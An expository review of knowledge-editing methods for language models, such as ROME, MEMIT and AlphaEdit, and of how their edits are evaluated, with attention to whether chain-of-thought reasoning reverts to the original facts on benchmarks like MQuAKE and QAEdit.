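# Chain-of-thought reasoning and the return of original facts after knowledge editing

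## Edited facts, chains of thought and reasoning models

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing single facts in a large language model without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that repeatedly predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one). Its knowledge is stored in its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some of that knowledge is wrong or becomes outdated, and retraining a model from scratch to correct one fact is far too expensive. Researchers have mostly tested edits by asking the edited model about the changed fact and checking the next few words. But language models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, so the edited fact also needs to persist throughout that reasoning.

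### What an edit is

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. An edit, written (s, r, o → o\*), keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. The triple with o is the original fact, and the triple with o\* is the new one.

The project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* gives a useful example of an edit. The subject is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is the city where it stands, and the edit changes Paris to Rome in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The new fact is deliberately false, because the model might already have partly known a true one. If the edited model puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the edit is almost certainly the reason. Meng and colleagues built a dataset of such falsehoods, CounterFact, with 21,919 records.

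A user might then ask the edited model for the official language of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The answer depends on the tower's city, the city's country, and the country's language, and only the first of these facts has changed. A model that uses the new fact goes from Rome to Italy to Italian, while one that uses the original fact goes from Paris to France to French. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because answering it requires chaining two or more facts.

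The example is clear because its two possible answers do not overlap. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) contains a similar but less clear example, in which an edit changes the location of Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland. Asked about official languages, the edited model placed the station in the Swiss canton of Aargau, listed Switzerland's four languages correctly, and then added that German is the main language at the station. German is official in both countries, so the last remark fits the original fact as well as the new one.

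### Changing the weights

Locate-then-edit methods find the parameters that seem to hold a fact and then overwrite them. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's internal vector separately. To locate facts, Meng and colleagues ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the answer, and then restored internal vectors one at a time to see which ones recovered it. Restoration had a strong effect at two sites. One was just before the answer, as expected. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where the MLPs had a larger effect than attention. Restoring MLP output there raised the probability of the right answer by up to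 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one matrix W in such an MLP as a lookup table. The table maps a key vector k, which represents the subject, to a value vector v, which encodes facts about the subject. The edit takes three steps.

1. Find the key k\*. ROME runs the name "Eiffel Tower" through the model behind 50 random snippets of text, each 2 to 10 tokens long, and averages the vectors that reach the matrix at the last token of the name.
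2. Find the value v\*. An optimizer searches for the vector that, put in place of the MLP's output at that token, makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". A second term in the objective holds the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" steady, so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Write the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

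Here C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and it is included to limit the damage to other entries in the table. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. The only information about Rome in this calculation comes from one short prompt and its completion.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, scaled the idea up to thousands of facts with a method named MEMIT. For every fact it looks for the vector that would produce the new answer, again from a template prompt with random text in front, and then spreads the necessary change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). In each layer the change is

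$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where K₁ holds the keys of the edited facts, R is the gap between the values they should return and the values they return now, and C₀ stands for everything the layer already stores. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts the difference, ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT only makes the squared error small. The looser condition scales much better. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edit prompts, against 21.0% for ROME applied fact by fact.

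AlphaEdit adds a guard for the facts that nobody meant to touch. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute a projection P onto their null space, meaning the directions that those keys (almost) never use. They then allow only changes of the form ΔP, for which

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the layer returns the same values for the protected facts as before. With 2,000 edits in Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new object to the original one in 98.9% of CounterFact cases, against about 66% for MEMIT.

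That score compares two probabilities after a short prompt, so a model can score well and still write bad text. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got 99.25% in the same setting, yet the edited models wrote incoherent prose. The released code for generating text seemed to be part of the problem. When they replaced it, the unedited models' scores recovered but the edited models' scores stayed low, and they could not tell whether the cause was another bug or the editing itself. This is a concern for reasoning because a chain of reasoning consists of generated text. The protection also has a limit, since at 5,000 edits the same model preferred the new object in only 49% of cases, no better than chance.

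Fine-tuning, the older and blunter way to change weights, trains on the new fact by gradient descent until "Rome" becomes probable, without computing a key or value. In the ROME experiments, Meng and colleagues tried a plain version on one layer of GPT-2 XL and a constrained version that limits how far any weight may move. Plain fine-tuning made the new object more probable than the original in every case, but it also affected similar subjects. The model preferred the right object for only 40.4% of them, compared with 78.1% before any edit and 75.4% under ROME. The limit raised that figure to 70.3%, but the edit then carried over to only 48.7% of rephrased prompts.

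Small changes to the training objective can greatly affect whether fine-tuning edits succeed. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of fine-tuning the same layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. FT-L trains the prediction at a single position to raise the probability of all the answer's tokens at once. FT-M uses the ordinary next-token loss on the answer and masks out the prompt. On counterfactual edits, FT-L succeeded 45% of the time and FT-M 100%, so a poor result for "fine-tuning" may only reflect the choice of loss function. Synthetic document finetuning is a related but much more intensive method that trains on many generated documents that take the new fact for granted.

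Another family, meta-learning methods such as MEND, trains a second network to turn a new fact into a weight change. Some methods leave the original weights alone and store the new fact in added parameters, and others keep it in an external memory and retrieve it when it is relevant to a question.

### Putting the new fact in the prompt

In-context editing changes none of the model's parameters. The simplest form, which Zhang and colleagues tested under the name ICE, puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question. A more elaborate form, IKE, also includes demonstrations of how to treat a new fact. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reproduces an IKE prompt meant to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. To teach the model to apply the new fact, one demonstration states that Louis Florencie's mother tongue is Russian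 and then completes a differently worded sentence about him with "Russian". To teach it not to change its answers about other people, another states that Rainer Maria Rilke's mother tongue is French and then completes a sentence about Moritz Cantor with "German".

In-context editing leaves the original fact in the model's weights, so an edit works only while the prompt outweighs that fact. ICE scored 70% on the counterfactual edits, compared with 99% for ROME. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge explains the gap.

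### The four standard tests

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, define the four tests that the field has settled on.

| Test | What a good edit achieves | With the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The model gives the new object for the edited prompt | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" → Rome |
| Generalization | It does so for paraphrases too | "Which city would you visit to see the Eiffel Tower?" → Rome |
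| Locality | Answers to unrelated questions stay as they were | The Louvre is still in Paris |
| Portability | Facts that depend on the edited one change with it | The official language of the tower's country → Italian |

Papers use different names for the same measures (efficacy for reliability, specificity for locality) and score them differently. Some researchers check only whether the new object has become more probable than the original one. Others use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct preceding tokens while scoring it. When Ren and colleagues let the model write freely and had a second model judge the answer, they did not get the near-perfect scores reported in earlier papers.

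In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, ROME succeeded on 99% of counterfactual edits, but its portability on them was only 56%. This is partly because ROME's edits run in one direction, from subject to object, so moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome does not add it to what the model lists when asked for Roman landmarks. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this edit, mostly on GPT-2, and found many limitations, even though an edited model can write a fluent sentence that places the tower across from St Peter's Basilica.

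### Chains of thought and reasoning models

The language question is a portability test, and writing out the steps seems like an obvious remedy. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A user can get one just by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" or showing the model a few worked examples. Every token that a model writes becomes input for the next one. A model that answers directly has to get from the tower to Rome to Italy to Italian inside its layers before it writes the first word of the answer. If it first writes that the tower stands in Rome, the next step is a question about Rome, which no edit has changed.

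This should suit an edited model, since the first step closely resembles the prompt that produced the edit. It also makes the answer depend more on that step, because if the model writes "Paris" there, sound reasoning will lead it to French.

An ordinary model asked to think step by step usually writes a few lines, in order, and stops. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the user asks for one. They mainly use reinforcement learning or distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, often ones with answers that a program can check, and training makes it more likely to write chains like those that led to right answers. In distillation, a model learns to imitate chains written by another reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models that Ren and colleagues edited, is a Llama model distilled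 from the output of DeepSeek-R1.

The resulting text, called the reasoning trace, usually sits between tags that separate it from the answer, and it can run to thousands of tokens. It tends to be less direct than a prompted chain. The model restates the question, tries a second approach, expresses doubt about a result and checks it against other information it has learned. These habits help in mathematics, but it is much less clear that they help a model whose information about one tower conflicts with everything else it has learned about Paris.

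An edit like ROME's targets one short answer to one short prompt, with at most ten tokens of random text before the subject's name. A reasoning trace may use the tower's location half a dozen times, far into a long text, and refer to it as "the tower" or "this landmark" in sentences the model wrote itself. In individual cases, Ren and colleagues found edited reasoning models that produced the correct next token and then reasoned back to the outdated fact. How often does this happen, and does step-by-step reasoning help an edit more than it harms it?

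## What consistent use of an edited fact means and how it is measured

To measure how often an edited model's reasoning returns to the original fact, researchers must first define what counts as a return. They cannot judge this from the final answer alone, because a chain of thought can go wrong and still end on the right word. For the Eiffel Tower edit and the question about the official language of the tower's country, the chain can turn out in at least six ways, and the table gives an invented example of each.

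| Outcome | Example chain | Answer | Final-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact used throughout | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Rome is in Italy. Italy's official language is Italian. | Italian | Correct |
| Original fact in an intermediate step and in the answer | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Paris is in France. France's official language is French. | French | Wrong |
| Original fact in an intermediate step, but the new answer | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The country is Italy. Italy's official language is Italian. | Italian | Correct |
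| New fact stated and then denied | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Wait, that is wrong, it is in Paris. So the country is France. | French | Wrong |
| New answer from an invented justification | Italian engineers built the Eiffel Tower, so the language must be Italian. | Italian | Correct |
| Text that no longer reasons | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome Rome Rome Rome | None | Wrong |

Scoring only the final answer marks three of these chains correct, but only the first should count as correct. Both chains that end in French are marked wrong, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. A model that writes "Paris" from the start has never used the edit. A model that writes "Rome" and then retracts it had the new fact available, but something later in its reasoning overrode it. These failures probably need different fixes, so some researchers count the retractions separately, as a self-refutation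 rate.

The score also cannot be used to tell which fact the model used when the original and new facts lead to the same answer, as they could if the edit moved the station from Germany to Switzerland. Searching the chain for "Paris" is unreliable too, since "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, not Paris" contains the word but uses the new fact.

The choice of test matters even for detecting outputs that no longer contain reasoning, which seems like the easiest failure to spot. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, edited Vision-R1, a reasoning model that takes images as well as text. They used a simple rule to check whether each output still had the tags that separate reasoning from answer, and a second language model to detect loops and garbled text. After fine-tuning, none of the outputs kept the tags, but the second model classified only 27.5% of them as broken. Most of the text was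 still readable, so the tag check alone would have overstated the damage.

### Single steps and whole questions

*Reason-KE++* gives a compact notation for multi-hop questions. *Reason-KE++* (2025) writes such a question as a chain of facts in which each object becomes the next subject:

$$C = [(s_1, r_1, o_1), \ldots, (s_n, r_n, o_n)], \qquad s_{i+1} = o_i$$

The last object is the answer, and an edit to one object usually changes those after it.

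Multi-hop accuracy is the share of whole questions that the model answers correctly, while hop-wise accuracy is the share of single steps that it gets right. *PokeMQA* (2023), which describes an editing system that splits a question into subquestions, uses a stricter measure than hop-wise accuracy, called Hop-Acc. It counts a question as correct only if every intermediate answer matches the correct path. Later papers often call this measure "hop-wise accuracy" too, so scores under that name can differ considerably depending on which measure was used.

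The next table shows how much the three scores can differ. Two hypothetical models each answer four three-step questions, and the third step gives the answer.

| | Model A: steps right | Model B: steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Question 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Question 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Question 4 | 3 only | 1 and 2 |
| Hop-wise accuracy | 8 of 12 (67%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
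| Multi-hop accuracy | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Hop-Acc | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

Both models get two thirds of their steps right. Model A scores well on multi-hop accuracy but reasons correctly from start to finish only once. Model B uses the edited fact every time but then fails at the last step, possibly for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Real systems show a similar gap. In one setting of *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025), the PokeMQA system scored 48.2% on multi-hop accuracy but 33.6% on Hop-Acc. In other settings of that comparison, the gap ranges from about 6 to 19 percentage points. *Hybrid-DMKG* (2025), which tests edits on questions that combine images and text, uses the stricter score as its main measure because a model can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps.

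Multi-hop accuracy is often generous in a second way. MQuAKE, the benchmark behind most of these numbers, comes with three phrasings of each question, and the usual rule gives credit if the model answers any of them correctly. *MQA-KEAL* (2024), a version of the task for Arabic, writes the two rules as

$$\text{M-Acc} = \mathbb{1}\Big[\bigvee_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} f^*(q) = o^*\Big], \qquad \text{H-Acc} = \mathbb{1}\Big[\bigwedge_{(s,r,o^*) \in \mathcal{P}^*} f^*(s,r) = o^*\Big]$$

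where f\* is the edited model, Q the set of phrasings and P\* the correct path after the edit. The first rule needs one success among the phrasings, and the second needs success at every step. If a model had a 30% chance with each phrasing and its errors were independent, it would get credit for 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the questions. Errors on three versions of one question are surely not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but a model that answers correctly one time in three can still get full credit.

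Taken literally, the second formula also requires asking the model about each step separately, whereas PokeMQA takes the steps from the model's own chain. The results can differ because a model may output "Rome" when asked only for the tower's location and still write "Paris" partway through a chain of thought. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses separate questions with GPT-J. It scores a rephrased question about the edited fact, a question about the unedited one, and the two-step question that joins them, with a prompt that discourages written reasoning. This shows whether the model has the facts it needs, but not how it would use them in a chain of thought.

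Reading the steps from the chain also has limits. *PokeMQA* acknowledges that Hop-Acc works only when the model breaks the question into an orderly sequence of subquestions. Requiring an exact match with one correct path would fail a model that reasons validly from Rome to the region of Lazio and then to Italy. When a model backtracks and checks its earlier steps, its reasoning trace has no fixed list of steps to compare.

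### Teacher forcing and free generation

All of these scores assume that the model wrote the chain itself. Much of the older evidence for editing methods comes from teacher forcing, which feeds the model the reference text instead of its own output.

Let x be the question and t₁, …, tₙ the tokens of the target text. In free generation the model picks each token from

$$p(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

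where the y's are tokens it has already written. Teacher forcing replaces them with the correct ones and checks whether the model's top choice is tᵢ:

$$\arg\max_y \; p(y \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}) = t_i$$

Suppose the target is the first chain in the table of outcomes, and the edited model still predicts "Paris" at the decisive token. The evaluator counts one error, then supplies "Rome" before the model predicts the next token. Even an unedited model would do well from there, because Rome is in Italy and Italians speak Italian. On a 20-token target, the edited model could match 19 tokens and score 95%, although on its own it would have written Paris, France, French.

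Teacher forcing also stops scoring at the last token of the target, so the test misses cases where the model would have gone on to write "Wait, that is wrong."

A near-perfect score under teacher forcing can hide an edit's failure. Huang and colleagues edited Vision-R1 to identify a photograph of the Central Library of UNAM, the Mexican university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit gets such a score under teacher forcing, where the model never writes a reasoning trace. When the model writes freely, it identifies the building as UNAM in its trace and rejects the edit.

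Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the usual scoring inflates results. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 items from three public collections of questions, and edited models only on questions that those models had answered wrongly. The new facts are therefore meant to be true, unlike those in CounterFact. They tested six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored every edit in two ways.

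- The usual way gives the model the same bare question that produced the edit, applies teacher forcing, stops at the length of the target and counts matching tokens.
- The realistic way adds a short instruction before the question, lets the model write until it reaches a stopping token, and has another language model, GPT-4o-mini, decide whether the answer is right.

The table shows success rates for single edits to Llama 2 7B Chat on QAEdit. GRACE stores edits in an external codebook and looks them up by input similarity. WISE keeps them in a side memory and uses a router to determine when to use it.

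| Method | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| Average | 96.8% | 38.5% |

The usual scoring barely separates the methods, and it puts WISE above ROME when ROME does almost three times as well in realistic use.

Several things change at once between the two columns, so Yang and colleagues varied them one at a time on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. With teacher forcing still in place, adding the instruction "Please answer the question:" lowered ROME's score from 98.5% to 93.0% and GRACE's from 99.8% to 41.2%. Since one short instruction can lower GRACE's score this much, several hundred words of reasoning are a serious test for any edit.

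With the instruction in place, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1%, FT-M's from 93.7% to 80.0% and WISE's from 83.8% to 59.2%. The largest drop for ROME and FT-M came when the model was allowed to continue past the length of the target. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, this lowered ROME's score from 78.3% to 55.6% and FT-M's from 75.1% to 52.8%. The model often gave the right answer and then added text that made it wrong. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model answered "April 1st", as intended, but went on to write that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

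These answers are only a few tokens long, so teacher forcing feeds in little correct text, and the teacher-forcing loss may look modest next to the 58-point drop in the table. A chain of thought is much longer, so teacher forcing can mask far more errors.

The 38.5% does not measure how often original facts resurface, because Yang and colleagues did not ask the models to reason in steps or count how many failures brought back the original answer. Some failures just repeated text, such as the name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, over and over. The results show that a high score under teacher forcing is poor evidence that an edit will hold when the model generates text freely. It is even weaker evidence after many edits, since the average success rate under realistic scoring was about 9% after 1,000 sequential edits.

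A model that does well on paraphrased test questions may still not use an edited fact consistently. In a progress report on the field, Yao, Chen and colleagues note that AlphaEdit reaches 91.13% on paraphrases in sequential editing of Llama 3 8B, but the text the edited model writes remains unsatisfactory. In their example, an edited model may name a company's new chief executive when asked directly, but revert to the old one in a story or a multi-hop question.

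### Language models as judges

When there are thousands of free-form chains to evaluate, another language model usually judges them. Even on short answers, a model judge is less brittle than string matching. When Yang and colleagues cut GRACE's answers to the length of the target, exact matching accepted 90.0% of them and GPT-4o-mini accepted 99.2%, because GPT-4o-mini also accepts different wording with the same meaning.

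A judge is much more useful when it reads the whole chain. It can detect that a model wrote "Paris" before answering "Italian", or that the argument about Italian engineers has nothing to do with the edit. Huang and colleagues use a score of this kind, Grounded Success, which gives credit only if the answer is right and the reasoning relies on the edited fact.

The judge has also learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but most editing benchmarks require it to mark a false statement as correct. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that many judges are bad at this. They took questions with known answers, replaced each reference answer with a false one, and wrote two candidate answers per question, one that agreed with the true reference and one that agreed with the false one. The judge only had to decide whether the candidate matched the reference it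 was given.

GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on a set of science questions with randomly chosen false references. Half of the candidate answers should be rejected, so a judge that rejected all of them would score 50%. Lee and colleagues found that the drop was especially severe when the reference and the candidate were both false and agreed, as they do when an edited model gives the new fact.

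They trace the errors to the judge's own knowledge. The gap almost disappeared when the replacement reference matched what the judge already believed. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and larger for stable facts than for fast-changing ones. The Eiffel Tower's location is well known and stable, which suggests a larger gap. But Rome is a plausible place for a monument, and plausible replacements did less harm than random ones (with plausible replacements, GPT-4o fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on the science questions).

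More careful instructions helped GPT-4o only partly. Asking it to reason step by step before judging widened the gap between true and false references from 48.7 to 66.2 points for random replacements on the science questions, but narrowed it for plausible ones. Choosing a different judge made more difference. On the random replacements, the version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the version that does not fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points. The problem therefore seems much smaller with the best recent judges, but many published scores come from older ones.

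In knowledge editing, a weak judge probably makes edits look worse than they are by rejecting good uses of the new fact. This should have little effect on Yang and colleagues' QAEdit results, because the target answers there are true. Their average realistic score of 55.7% on CounterFact is more likely to be too low. Lee and colleagues did not test GPT-4o-mini, and they tested judges on answers about a sentence long, not on chains of thought, so the size of the error on either dataset is unknown.

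One way to avoid this problem is to ask the judge what a text claims, not whether the claim is correct. The answer to "Does this passage place the tower in Paris?" does not depend on where the judge believes the tower is.

### Consistency over longer passages

*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that had edited models write whole articles, when nearly all tests checked only the next few tokens. It used GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2, with GPT-4 for in-context editing only, and none of the tasks involved a chain of thought. The results are therefore dated, but the design carries over well to reasoning.

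Each test uses separate prompts to request two articles, one about the subject of the edit, such as the Eiffel Tower, and one about something closely tied to it, such as the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands. Rosati and colleagues then check whether the articles reflect the edit, whether they keep other facts intact, and whether they contradict themselves or each other. For part of this work, annotators judged whether a passage supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the new fact, the original fact, and other facts that were true before the edit. These labels distinguish a passage that doesn't mention Rome from one that places the tower in Paris again.

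With Llama 2 7B Chat, ROME scored 5.4 on a seven-point automatic rating of how well the article about the edited subject reflected the edit, compared with 2.2 for the unedited model. The edit showed less clearly in the related article, where ROME scored 3.5 and the unedited model 2.0. Ratings for self-consistency within the subject article fell from 6.9 to 6.4, and ratings for consistency between the two articles fell more, from 6.6 to 5.8.

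Some passages did contradict themselves, however. One edited model wrote that Nintendo created the iPod and, in the next sentence, that Apple did. Rosati and colleagues found such cases by reading 200 of the lowest-rated samples, so the cases don't show how often these contradictions occur.

The standard short tests barely predicted these ratings. Their correlations with the ratings for self-consistency and for keeping other facts intact lay between −0.08 and 0.05, and their correlations with the rating for reflecting the edit were only 0.10 to 0.17. Noisy ratings may explain some of this weakness. The students who rated passages on the seven-point scale agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement). Annotators who only had to say whether a passage supported or contradicted a given statement reached about 0.65, although they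 were four of the study's own authors.

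## Step-by-step answers to questions that depend on an edited fact

Prompting an ordinary edited model to reason in steps usually raises its accuracy on multi-hop questions, but by much less than expected. If the edit has damaged the model, reasoning in steps can lower its accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether an edit changes the answers that depend on the edited fact.

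### How MQuAKE is built

Zhong and colleagues started from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept 37 common relations and the 20% of entities with the most links in Wikipedia. They drew chains of two to four facts and discarded any chain with a fact that GPT-J could not recall. ChatGPT then wrote three phrasings of a question for each chain. They edited one or more facts in each chain, replacing its object with a random one that occurs with the same relation, and kept an edit only if it changed the final answer.

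One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before editing, the answer is Emeryville, because WALL-E's creator is Andrew Stanton and his employer, Pixar, is based there. One edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. To reach the new answer, Beijing, the model must also recall that the University of Glasgow employed Watt, an unedited fact that the original answer did not depend on.

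The counterfactual part of the benchmark, MQuAKE-CF, has 9,218 questions, and most studies use a subset of 3,000. A smaller part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 questions about real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as the change of British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak.

Zhong and colleagues edited the facts for one question at a time. They then asked the question after worked examples that gave only answers, and again after worked examples that showed step-by-step reasoning. The table gives their results in percent. MEND edits a model by using a second network to compute the weight change, and Vicuna-7B is a fine-tuned version of the first Llama model.

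| Model and editor | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop, direct | Multi-hop, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, unedited | – | 62.4 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
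| Vicuna-7B, fine-tuning | 21.7 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, MEND | 69.2 | 48.2 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, ROME | 99.7 | 92.1 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, MEMIT | 95.8 | 84.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

Chain of thought helped every editing method except fine-tuning, which had failed to insert most of the facts in the first place. ROME gained the most, nearly tripling its score on GPT-J. These models are now old and weak, so the scores themselves are mostly of historical interest.

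Even so, the edited models did badly. When asked about the facts one by one, GPT-J edited with ROME recalled the whole chain for 84.6% of the questions, but with a chain of thought it answered only 19.9% of the questions correctly. The edit explains only part of this low accuracy, a drop of about 20 points, because the unedited model recalled every fact and still answered only 39.5% correctly.

In September 2024, Zhong and colleagues repaired the benchmark's 3,000-question subset because some of its questions needed conflicting facts. For example, one question might make James Watt the creator of WALL-E while another gives the film a different creator. No model can satisfy both if an editor inserts all the facts together. The conflicts should matter much less when each question gets its own edited model, as in the table, but scores on large batches from before and after the repair are not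 strictly comparable.

The filter for known facts also used only GPT-J. Unedited Vicuna-7B recalled the whole chain for 62.4% of the questions, so some of its failures were not caused by editing. Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Propagation and Pitfalls* that MQuAKE's questions state every link in the chain, while real questions often leave the necessary facts implicit.

### Why a written step should help

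Researchers call the intermediate entity in a two-hop question the bridge entity. In "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", the bridge entity is France.

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, studied how Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answer such questions directly. They describe a circuit, meaning a set of components that together perform a task, with three stages:

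1. In the early layers, the model works out the bridge entity at the last token of the phrase that describes it.
2. In the middle layers, it moves the bridge entity and the second relation ("official currency") to the last token of the question.
3. In the later layers, it combines the two at that token and produces the answer.

They tested this account by replacing the internal representation of France at the last token with that of China. If the account is right, the answer should change to the renminbi. Such replacements changed the answer as predicted in 85% of cases in Llama 3 and 97% in Qwen2.5. Replacing the relation worked less often, in about 56% of cases in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2.5.

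The circuit can fail even when the model knows both facts. When Llama 3 answered correctly, Yao and colleagues could detect the bridge entity at the last token 67.8% of the time, and it first appeared around layer 13 of 32 on average. For questions whose second fact the model knew but never used successfully in any two-hop question, they could detect the bridge entity only 17.7% of the time. In these questions it first appeared around layer 21, probably too late for the remaining layers to use it. When they copied the bridge entity's representation to the last token, the model answered many of these questions correctly.

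Editing adds another way for the model to fail, because it changes only certain layers. ROME edits an early layer and takes effect when the subject's representation reaches that layer. If the edited fact comes second in the chain, its subject is the bridge entity, which the question never names. The model may not compute that entity until after the edited layer, in which case it retrieves the original fact. Editing the first fact at a late layer can also fail, because the model may have already used the original version by then.

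*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* measured this by applying ROME to different layers of GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The model answered every question directly, without step-by-step reasoning. "Alone" is the share of rephrased questions about the edited fact that the model answered correctly, and "two-hop" is the share of full two-hop questions it answered correctly.

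| Edited layer | First fact edited: alone | First fact edited: two-hop | Second fact edited: alone | Second fact edited: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

In the last column, moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 made the model much worse at recalling the edited fact but better at using it as the second step. In the first-fact columns, both scores fell, so weak recall may explain much of the two-hop decline there.

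Yao and colleagues found the same asymmetry in newer models. In Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 16.7% when the edited fact came first and 7.8% when it came second. WISE, which edits a late layer, scored 49.9% and 67.4% in the same two cases.

A written chain of thought avoids the problem of layers by putting the intermediate answer into the text, so that it passes through every layer, including the edited one. One MQuAKE edit changes Satyajit Ray's child from Sandip Ray to Kisshomaru Ueshiba, and the question asks for the citizenship of "the child of the creator of Feluda" without naming Ray. A model that reasons in steps first writes that Satyajit Ray created Feluda. It then completes a sentence like "Satyajit Ray's child is", which is almost exactly the prompt used to make the edit.

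With the second fact edited at layer 5, GPT-J answered the unedited first step correctly 74.9% of the time and the edited second step 79.7% of the time. If it did as well on each step of a written chain, and the errors were independent, it would answer about 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 3.9% when answering directly. The same rough calculation gives 84% with the first fact edited, compared with 28.3% directly.

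Yao and colleagues give similar reasons for expecting chain of thought to help. Each written step stays in the context for later steps to use, a single-hop question needs a simpler circuit, and the model can reuse knowledge in its early layers at every step. They also suggest that writing the steps activates knowledge that a direct answer would miss, though this could presumably help the model recall an original fact as well as a new one. They ran no chain-of-thought experiment, and they acknowledge that intermediate steps can still be inconsistent. For example, a model could state the new fact and then reject it.

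### Edits that reach the second step

Another approach is to change the edit so that the model can use it without writing out its reasoning. The simplest version repeats the ROME edit in several layers. When the edit was repeated in six layers of GPT-J, two-hop accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8% if the edited fact came second, but fell from 28.3% to 23.3% if it came first. The repeated edit also affected CounterFact prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change. The model ranked the original answer higher on only 17.0% of these prompts, compared with 76.3% after a single edit at layer 5. Its text also became much more repetitive.

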